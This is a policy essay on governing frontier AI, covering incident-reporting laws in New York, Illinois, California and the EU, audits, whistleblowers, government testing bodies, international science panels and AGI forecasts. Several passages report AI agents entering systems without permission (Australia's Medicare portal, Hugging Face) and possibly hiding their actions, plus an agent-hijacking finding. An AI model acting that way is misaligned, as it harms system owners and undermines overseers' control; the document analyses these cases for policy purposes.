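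Lazar concedes that forecasters have often been wrong about technology. Writers predicted that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets and that AI-generated content would wreck democratic elections. They inferred what a technology would do from what it could do, and paid too little attention to how people and institutions would respond. Lazar proposes the narrower question of what hazards and opportunities would arise, given today's institutions, if AI gained abilities that plausibly extend its current ones. For example, large platform companies will probably control many AI agents, which would tend to concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can identify and resist this pressure without predicting how things will turn out.

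He cites biased algorithms as a case where anticipation worked. Researchers showed early on that software trained on past decisions could discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. The harm has so far been smaller than their papers might have led people to fear, and he credits their warnings. This is plausible, but the fears could also have been exaggerated from the start. The same doubt applies to every successful warning, which makes it hard to show that anticipatory governance works.

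*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason for patience. New inventions usually take a long time to become products that people use, so society can watch and adapt. Lazar replies that AI can spread much faster than earlier technologies, because companies can send out an update that puts a new model into software hundreds of millions of people already use. He agrees that some sectors will be slow. Patience is therefore safer for AI in hospitals, for example, where staff must change how they work, than for AI in a search engine or an office program.

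Lazar admits that speculation about systems wholly unlike today's is probably a bad strategy, because nothing constrains it. He thinks transformative AI is a different case, since it will probably resemble current systems in design and arrive in a world much like the present one. The argument about design is shaky. He notes that DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, has an architecture similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. But someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 would have had little idea of what R1 could do. Similar design helps people study and modify future systems, but it is much less useful for predicting their capabilities.

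The last objection is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Salvaggio adds that the promise of AGI gives leaders an excuse for delay, as when people accept rising energy use today in the hope that AGI will solve climate change. Lazar answers that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that only evidence can show whether concern for one issue reduces concern for another.

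*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the public can worry about only one AI problem at a time. However, the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. A committee's time and a regulator's budget are different, because an hour or a dollar spent on one problem is not available for another. Some measures avoid that competition. A duty to report serious incidents,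 for instance, would bring in information about both a discriminatory hiring system and an agent that had broken into another company's network, if legislators defined "serious" broadly enough.

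## Getting information out of AI companies and expertise into government

New York and Illinois have both passed laws requiring developers to report serious AI incidents, an early attempt to reduce the developers' information advantage. But both laws define those incidents narrowly. If an agent broke into another company's network, the break-in would usually not count unless it injured someone, caused more than a billion dollars of damage or involved deceiving the agent's own developer.

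### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders know least about models that a developer has not released. A company can use a model internally for months, and let it write much of the code for its successor, before anyone else has tried it. New York will require a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model used only inside the company will not need one.

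Failed safety tests also tend to stay private, which can make published results misleading. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five, a developer that tests five dangerous versions has a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the results are independent. Anyone who read only about the pass would think the model much safer than the full record suggested. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers routinely adjust a model until it passes. Drug trials had the same problem, and since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it in advance. Neither New York nor Illinois requires developers to register safety tests.

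Incidents can stay hidden because when an AI agent enters a system it should not, the system's owner may not notice and the agent's developer may prefer not to disclose it. Developers also lack full information themselves, because other firms build their models into products that the developers do not run. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report to describe how this information is fragmented, which leaves it unclear who is best placed to reduce which risk.

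A lack of information makes it hard for governments to write sensible rules. A legislature might want to require stronger safeguards on any model that can break into a hospital's network unaided. It would need to know how close current models are to doing this and how often existing safeguards fail, but developers hold most of the evidence on both. Companies can call a rule unworkable because they dislike it, or steer its details towards what they already do, and officials without their own information have to rely on what others tell them.

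Winter and Bullock recommend getting that information both through public disclosure and through confidential reports to an agency. Academics, campaigners and rival firms can all check what companies publish, but trade secrets limit how much a law can reasonably require. Companies can share far more in confidence, but then only the agency can check it. An agency that starts collecting such reports late will be bad at reading them and keeping them safe.

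The United States nearly had a confidential federal reporting system. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their internal safety results and how they protected model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, a law on defence production. After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the bureau abandoned the rule, leaving the states to build their own systems.

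### What companies must publish

Large developers were publishing safety policies and "system cards" (reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) before any law required it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires much of this from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

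The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

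With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less, mostly basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

Anyone can read these documents, but few people can check them, because the developer chooses the tests and writes the summary. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies each redaction and keeps the full version for five years. False statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule should discourage lies, but it does less to stop a company from running a weak test and describing it accurately.

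The Act also gives large developers an incentive to promise little, because they face fines for breaking their own frameworks. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication has some value because competitors and journalists may notice the weaker commitments, but the law sets no minimum safety standard for them to hold the company to. Xavier reports that evidence on how well company safety frameworks work in practice is still limited.

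The fines are small for companies of this size. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. For a company that only just qualifies as large, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

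### Incident reports

A system card describes a model at release, whereas incident reports show what went wrong afterwards. Under the RAISE Act, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days instead of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Members of the public can also file reports in both states, and in California these go to the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025).

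The department that oversees AI safety is a bank regulator with experience in incident reporting. Banks and insurers have reported cyber incidents to it within 72 hours since 2017. It can also write rules for AI developers and add reporting requirements. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and roads for a budget.

The Act covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

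- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

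Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report under the first heading if the thief had not yet used them, though that is probably when a government would most want to know. The definition also leaves out most other near misses.

The office has to rely largely on the information it receives because the Act gives it no express power to inspect a company or run its own tests. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, so the public will instead get an annual summary, starting in 2028, that anonymises and combines the incidents.

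New York requires large developers to send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule the office accepts. This could give officials their first regular information about unreleased models. How much they learn will depend on how thoroughly developers assess their own models.

### Whistleblowers

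Employees can reveal failed tests, ignored warnings and security holes that a company leaves out of its reports, and they can do so before anyone outside knows what to ask. They also take a large personal risk by speaking. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity.

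Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the more detailed whistleblower protections of the two new laws. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Contracts cannot prevent these disclosures. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

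But a "covered employee" is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered that the company's models could be stolen would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act does not list retaliation among the violations subject to fines, and it does not protect disclosures to journalists. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

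Most people at frontier companies also have some protection under California's general law, which covers anyone who reports a breach of any law or regulation. Winter and Bullock think this leaves a serious gap, because much of what could go wrong with AI is legal. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. A company that released such a model to everyone without warning would probably have broken no law. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves those risks.

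The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would fill much of the gap by protecting people who warn of substantial and specific dangers, whether or not anyone had broken a law. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazardous safety or security conditions. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026, but most staff at frontier AI companies work in the United States.

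Even well-protected whistleblowers are an unreliable source, because they come forward when they are alarmed and may know only part of the story. An agency that gets a warning about a model's behaviour needs people who can tell a real danger from a misunderstanding or a workplace dispute.

### Independent audits

An auditor can look for facts that a company has no reason to volunteer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI assessment, describes the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that it put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told a congressional investigation that this preference was the competitive reason for building the system. Investigators could find the bias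 because it appeared in what customers saw. Many of the risks from frontier models don't appear in what customers see, so an auditor needs access inside the company.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the audits begin has 90 days before the requirement applies to it.

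The auditor gets every document reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their notes. It chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

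These powers are strong, but the audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, on frameworks, publications and internal risk summaries. Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge both whether a company follows its safety policy and whether the policy is good. Illinois clearly requires only the first, so a company could pass by following a poor policy. The auditor checks how the company says it identifies and responds to incidents, but has no express duty to check that it reported them, because the reporting duty is in a different section.

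The state has less access than the auditor. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for the audit report, but the company may still redact it. If an auditor finds something alarming in a confidential file, the Act does not require the auditor to tell the state directly. Large developers that skip the audit face the same fines as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that fears a damaging report might find it cheaper to skip the audit and pay the first fine.

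It is also unclear who will do the audits. Few organisations understand frontier models well enough, and those that do often already work with the developers. California has therefore started to regulate the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law enacted on 9 September that creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, a year after Illinois will need auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case for enforcement.

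Legislators softened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and a general rule against relationships that would impair the auditor's independence. An auditor who merely hopes to join the company after the audit would not break the first rule, and whether they break the second will depend on how officials apply it. The 12-month ban would have mattered in a field this small, but it might also have left very few people willing to do audits.

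California's SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists as enacted the same day, sets up "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems. A July bill analysis described a seven-member commission, with two seats for AI businesses, that would write the standards, but the final law gives that work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. California will therefore have rules for auditors and a scheme for approving assessors, but frontier developers there can still decline to hire either.

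### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Audits check a company against a list of requirements, so they tend to miss anything not on the list. An embedded evaluator can ask staff what worries them, look at failed tests and follow a model during development.

The clearest example so far is METR's 11-week placement at Anthropic. METR reported on 5 November, so the placement must have begun by 20 August, before either company made its pledge. The placement shows that embedding is practical, but it is weak evidence that the pledges have changed anything. It also gave outsiders an estimate of Anthropic's pace, which no law required the company to publish anything about.

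Anthropic had already proposed rules for such access in its June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part. The framework would make independent evaluation a legal duty within six months of a law's passage. Evaluators would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish a review of whether the company's reasoning was sound and its redactions appropriate. Apart from confidential information, they could publish more or less what they liked, including criticism of how the company had treated them.

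That is better than the terms most auditors work under. But the exception for confidential information is wide enough to cover the evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report, because research methods are normally considered confidential. The evaluator can tell readers that a redaction was excessive, but they still may not know what was removed. Sending the full version to a government agency would be one way around this, but the September pledges cannot guarantee that, and a company can withdraw a pledge without paying a fine. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

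### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can require AI companies to give it access to their models. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can then order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer for refusing access.

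The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of New York's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Most follow a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Winter and Bullock note that the code requires much more detail than the American state laws do, including a separate report on how each model meets the company's safety framework. Some of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office but is never made public.

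| Law | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as New York | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

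For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

The Act is weaker on unreleased models. Its duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that an American developer keeps for its own research may not be covered until release. Ordering a company to withdraw a popular model would also disrupt the European businesses that rely on it, which is the problem Collingridge described. In December 2026 the enforcement powers were only four months old, too recent to judge by their results.

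### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. A delay like this includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. The two dates do not show how long each stage took, and different channels would shorten each.

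If OpenAI had noticed on the day, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 21 June, 81 days sooner, and California's 15-day deadline would have produced one by 3 July, 69 days sooner. But the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and they probably would not have helped if they had been. Opening files on a portal causes no death or injury and far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it would count as a reportable incident only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California's law was in force, but its definition is very similar.

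The European code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest because it asks for a report within five days of discovering a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether this breach was serious enough, and any report would have gone to Brussels. A New York report would have gone to the Department of Financial Services, which may pass information to other governments but does not have to. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent has entered.

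The other channels would have done little better. A whistleblower could have contacted the Australian government, but Illinois law protects disclosures only to state and federal authorities and certain colleagues, and only about catastrophic risks or violations of the Act. An annual audit might have found the incident months later. Testing before release could have shown that the agent tended to go where it should not. That might have prevented the incident, but it could not have revealed that the incident had happened. An evaluator with access to the agent's logs might have spotted the breach within days. A confidentiality agreement could have stopped the evaluator from telling anyone except OpenAI, though OpenAI could no longer have claimed not to know once it was told.

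A duty to notify the victim would have worked. Australian privacy law already makes organisations warn people when a serious leak exposes their data, but the duty falls on whoever holds the data, and they cannot report a breach they haven't noticed. A matching rule could require developers who discover that their agent has entered a system without permission to tell the system's owner within 72 hours. New York's office could perhaps introduce something like this through its power to add reporting requirements, although a developer might argue in court that the rule went too far beyond the Act's definition of an incident.

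The duty could cover only cases in which an agent got round an access control or opened files that were plainly not public. Developers would object that agents visit huge numbers of web pages, and that a badly configured site may leave private files where anyone can open them. That objection would be reasonable if the duty covered every odd page an agent loaded. Under the narrower duty, a false alarm would mean one email for the developer to send and an hour or two of checking for the recipient.

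A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident. New York's reporting period starts when a company decides that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company reads few of its agents' logs, it will learn very little, and the period may never start. A notification rule would therefore also need to require companies to monitor what their agents do outside the companies' own systems.

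### The governments' own testers

A government can test AI models itself instead of relying on companies' accounts of them. Its testers, who have no stake in a launch, can try to get dangerous help out of a model or break its safeguards. If they test before release, the developer can still fix what they find. But testers may get only a few weeks, the company may change the model after they finish, and a clean result may mean only that they missed an attack that works.

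Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known of these bodies. It grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It is part of a government department and has no legal right to see a model before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, beginning with promises they made at an international summit in 2023.

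The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It also cannot compel companies to give it access. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Congress had allowed up to $10 million that year to set it up, a small sum compared with the billions spent by the companies whose models it tests. The British institute shares results with it, and the two have tested some models together before release.

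In 2025 staff at the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate websites on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. By combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, an attacker could take over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate, because the finding improved its product and caused no lasting embarrassment. Voluntary access has not yet faced its hardest test, which would be a finding that delayed an expensive launch when a rival was about to release a competing model.

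The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. In 2025 it had about 125 staff, but they also handle standards, research and industrial policy, so only some can test frontier models. The Commission's right to appoint outside experts partly makes up for this, but those experts come from the same small group that the companies, the auditors and the British institute all want to hire.

Pay is a large part of the hiring problem. The most senior researchers at the British institute could earn £145,000 in 2025, more than half of it from a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. Most American federal pay scales stop just short of $200,000. In June that year Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would have exceeded the British institute's budget for the year. Some people accept the lower pay because they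 believe in the work or want to see several companies' models. Others take a government job as a step towards one at those companies. This spreads knowledge in both directions, but it also gives them a reason not to offend a future employer.

The states are less prepared. New York has put a financial regulator in charge of its law and Illinois an emergency agency, and neither agency has a laboratory for testing models. Winter and Bullock doubt that states can generally protect and use detailed confidential reports, and would leave them to the federal government. But the federal government has dropped its own reporting rule, so the practical choice for now is between state offices that have to learn as they go and no mandatory American system.

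Better pay would cost little by the standards of national budgets. Giving 100 technical staff in London a raise of £145,000 each, enough to double even the highest salary, would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and tax. The raise would not match the best industry offers, but it would make the gap easier to accept for people who already want the job. Ministers find this difficult mainly because other public employees would reasonably ask why someone who tests AI models should earn several times as much as a senior doctor.

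## Bringing scientific assessment to legislators

Legislators cannot decide how to vote from test results and incident reports alone. Few have the training to interpret them, and the scientists who could help often disagree. Someone has to summarize the research briefly enough for busy legislators to use, and the easiest way to shorten it is to leave out the disagreement.

A good adviser tells legislators what experts agree on, which evidence or assumption divides them, and whether the dispute affects the decision at hand. For example, scientists may disagree about whether an AI agent that breaks into a network has a goal of its own, but a duty to report the break-in makes sense either way. Legislators who hear only that experts disagree still have no way to choose, and an adviser who presents one side's view as settled will lose their trust as soon as a lobbyist brings in a professor who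 disagrees.

### Two international panels

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for a regular review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the more than 100 experts who wrote it. According to Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy.

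The ban on policy recommendations goes back to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the series. Authors must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. For the first report, the chair could settle any dispute that the advisory panel could not, and members who still objected could put their views in a footnote or an appendix. This procedure lets scientists finish on time and stops any government from blocking a finding it dislikes. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to disown the result.

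Readers can still mistake a review of the evidence for advice. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the sustainable development institute IISD, credits the report in its title with recommendations that the report avoided making. IISD lists China among the countries on the advisory panel, but not the United States, which declined to back the 2026 edition. Members of Congress can still use the science, but they cannot present it as endorsed by their own government.

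The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

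The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

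The panel has to report every year and may issue short briefs in between. It published its first report in July 2026, and the next will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. In the July report, the panel describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That wording allows for dissent but does not help a legislator find out who dissented or why.

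The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested instead that a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and, with a two-thirds majority, change its wording. The footnotes would be useful to legislators. The power to change the wording is riskier, because the proposal included it to win political support, and a political majority could remove an awkward finding.

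Independence is another concern. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative support, partly because its agencies compete for money and mandates. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues for publishing each member's declaration. The European Medicines Agency does this in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Publication seems better for AI. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, sits on the UN panel. Her knowledge of frontier AI is a good reason to include her, but readers need to know about her employer's interests to allow for them.

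Legislators should not treat agreement between the two international bodies as independent confirmation. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report on matters including the evidence dilemma.

The UN panel's first brief shows how scientists can present a dispute in a usable form. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives two readings of the incident. The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training methods may give agents their own goals and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

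These readings point to different laws. Poor security calls for stricter rules on where companies test their agents, but a problem with training calls for scrutiny of how they build them. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. However, the press release also contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is probably what a hurried legislator would remember. That sentence makes it harder to distinguish between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, as Bengio said people should when he spoke to reporters on the day of the release (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

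### The office that Congress closed

Neither panel works for a particular legislature. A congressional committee that wants to know whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover the models it is worried about cannot send the question to the UN. Congress once had an office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, with equal numbers from each party. Committees requested studies, and the staff carried them out with advisers from industry, universities and campaign groups. The reports set out options and their likely consequences but left the choice to Congress. Advisers did not have to endorse a report, because the office took full responsibility for it.

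The office produced about 750 reports. It refused to recommend policy but still got into political fights. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and then stood by it.

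Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Republicans had just won both chambers on a promise of smaller government and wanted to start by cutting Congress's own budget, which included about $22 million a year for the office. Critics also complained that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which often took a year or two, arrived too late to be useful. Such delays would be a greater problem with AI. At METR's four-month doubling rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow 64-fold during a two-year study.

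People who want to rebuild this capacity disagree about where to put it. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive the office simply by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. That same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team. The National Academy of Public Administration also recommended in 2019 that Congress strengthen its existing advisers instead of recreating the old office. That route is politically easier because it needs no new institution. But Congress could design a revived office for speed. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for briefings of about four pages. An American office could answer most questions about AI at that length, revise the answers every few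 months, and save long studies for subjects that change slowly.

| Body | Who appoints it | Position on policy | How often it reports | How it handles dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | No recommendations | About once a year | Chair decides; the first report's rules allowed dissenting footnotes or an appendix |
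| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No recommendations | Once a year, with briefs in between | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Board of 12 members of Congress chose the director, who hired the staff | Options, without choosing among them | When Congress asked | Office took responsibility; advisers need not endorse |

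Of the three, only the American office could tell a committee how the evidence applied to a decision it faced, and it was also the only one that a single legislature could close.

### Two dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI are a good test of whether an adviser can report a disagreement fairly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, while the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) expected it in 2047.

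Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects rapid change much sooner. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Eli Lifland and a colleague, gives his median date for a major milestone as mid-2028. An adviser would mislead legislators by telling them that experts expect AGI between 2028 and 2050, or by averaging the dates to 2039, because the forecasts are about different events.

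The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI lagged could therefore delay the date by years. Kokotajlo's milestone was an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. A company could reach that point while AI was still mediocre at other work, such as trial law.

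The institute's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only after 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, but a legislator who heard only "2050" would think the experts expected AGI sooner than they do.

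These differences do not explain the whole gap. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated coders to speed up AI research, so that broader abilities follow fairly soon. People with later dates often expect slow experiments, scarce chips or a lack of good data to hold research back even when programming takes very little effort. Evidence can help settle the disagreement. For instance, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before supports the earlier dates, though outsiders could not check it.

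Neither forecast deserves much confidence as a date. The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kokotajlo's date had been late 2029 about three months earlier, and he moved it partly because new models had performed well. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but a legislator should know that the date can move by more than a year in one quarter.

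An adviser could put both forecasts on half a page:

| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Whose forecast | Median of an expert panel | Daniel Kokotajlo |
| What would have to exist | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers |
| Median date | 2050 | Mid-2028 |
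| Condition | Only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80 per cent | No such condition |
| What would count against it | AI outperforming strong professionals in most office occupations by the early 2030s | AI companies still relying on large teams of human programmers in 2030 |

The adviser should then relate the forecasts to the decision. Suppose Congress passed a bill in 2027 to create a testing agency that takes three years to staff. The agency would be ready in 2030, about 20 years before the experts' median date but after Kokotajlo's milestone. Someone who accepts the experts' forecast could reasonably call the bill early, though not useless, since a 40 per cent chance by 2050 easily allows for earlier dates. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's would call it late and look for a faster measure, such as seconding testers from other agencies. To remove the difference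 in definitions, the adviser could also ask both groups for the chance of one clearly defined event before January 2029, when the new Congress ends.

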